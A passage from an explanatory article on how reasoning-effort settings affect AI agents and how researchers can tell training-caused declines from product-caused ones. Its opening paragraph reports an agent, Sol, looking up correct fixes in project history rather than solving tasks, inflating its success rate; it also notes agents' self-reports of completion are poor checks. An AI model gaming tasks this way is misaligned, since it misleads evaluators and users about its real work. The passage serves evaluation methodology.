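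Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from Sol finding the answer instead of working it out. The correct fix for each programming task was still in the project's history, and Sol looked at it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

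They recommend starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest if a check shows the work failed. On the terminal tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 76.1% to 83.0% and lowered its cost by 8.7%, compared with the best-performing fixed setting. Part of the gain must come from the second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get. The method also needs a reliable check, and an agent's own report that it has finished is a poor substitute. Letting the models choose an effort level from the task description worked no more reliably than assigning levels at random.

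Low effort seems to be enough for some work. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 routine jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. Each job included one item that the agent couldn't complete within the rules, and a forbidden tool that would have completed it. In 840 runs, the agents never used the forbidden tool, and Xu and Wu report that the agents did the work correctly at both low and maximum effort. Low effort used about 43% fewer output tokens and 20% less time. The total bill would fall by less than 43%, because the agents read far more text than they wrote, and input tokens fell by only 14–18%.

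The prompt contained the rules and the steps were clear, so extra reasoning had little to improve in these jobs. The result supports using low effort for similar clerical queues, but not for office work that requires judgement about unclear cases.

Less effort is a good use of resources when the user gets the same completed work sooner or for less money. It underserves the user when the work comes back incomplete or wrong and the same model would probably have finished it at a higher setting. Users accept some of that risk when they knowingly choose low effort, but not when the default changes without their knowledge.

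### Telling a training cause from a product cause

Researchers can find the cause of a decline by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating the same tasks after each change.

| What to change | What to keep the same | Likely cause if the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the product's system prompt | Weights, effort, tools, tasks | The system prompt |
| Restore the old effort setting | Weights, prompt, tools, tasks | The new default |
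| Use a fresh session in place of a resumed one | Weights, prompt, effort, tasks | The handling of the conversation history |
| Replace the new model with the old one | Prompt, effort, tools, tasks | A change in the weights, and so in training |

Anthropic made the comparison in the top row when it removed lines from Claude Code's prompt. Users can roughly repeat it by sending the same request through the API, without the product's instructions. Training is the likely cause if the answers are still short without the prompt and at the old effort level, while an older model answers the same request completely.

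Training and a word limit can also act together. Suppose an old model completes 90% of its tasks without a word limit and 89% with one, while a new model completes 90% without the limit and 80% with it. Removing the limit brings the new model back to 90%, but training has still made it more sensitive to the limit. Detecting this interaction requires testing both models with and without the limit. Anthropic's evaluation showed the same 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it gave no sign of one.

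Comparing old and new versions also requires well-chosen questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4. According to early reports on the paper, accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from about 97% to under 3%. But as AI Snake Oil pointed out, all the numbers in that test were prime. A model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime" would fall from 100% to 0% on such a test without losing any ability. The paper reports a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%, on a test that included both prime and non-prime numbers.

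An effort label can also mislead. "Medium" may mean a different amount of reasoning in a new model, so researchers should compare the two versions at several levels and record the tokens each uses. They should also put the same date in both prompts and alternate between the versions, because scores can vary with the time of day or week. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* reports that regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in one fixed model's scores over three months.

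Outsiders can't always be sure they are testing the same weights, even when the model's name stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those six days and 71.0 on the others. Different weights or different hidden instructions could explain this.

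Even a clean difference in behavior between two sets of weights doesn't show that a reward caused it, because new versions usually differ in their training examples too. OpenAI and Anthropic could test this by retraining their models with only the reward changed, as Meta did with Love reactions, but their users can't.
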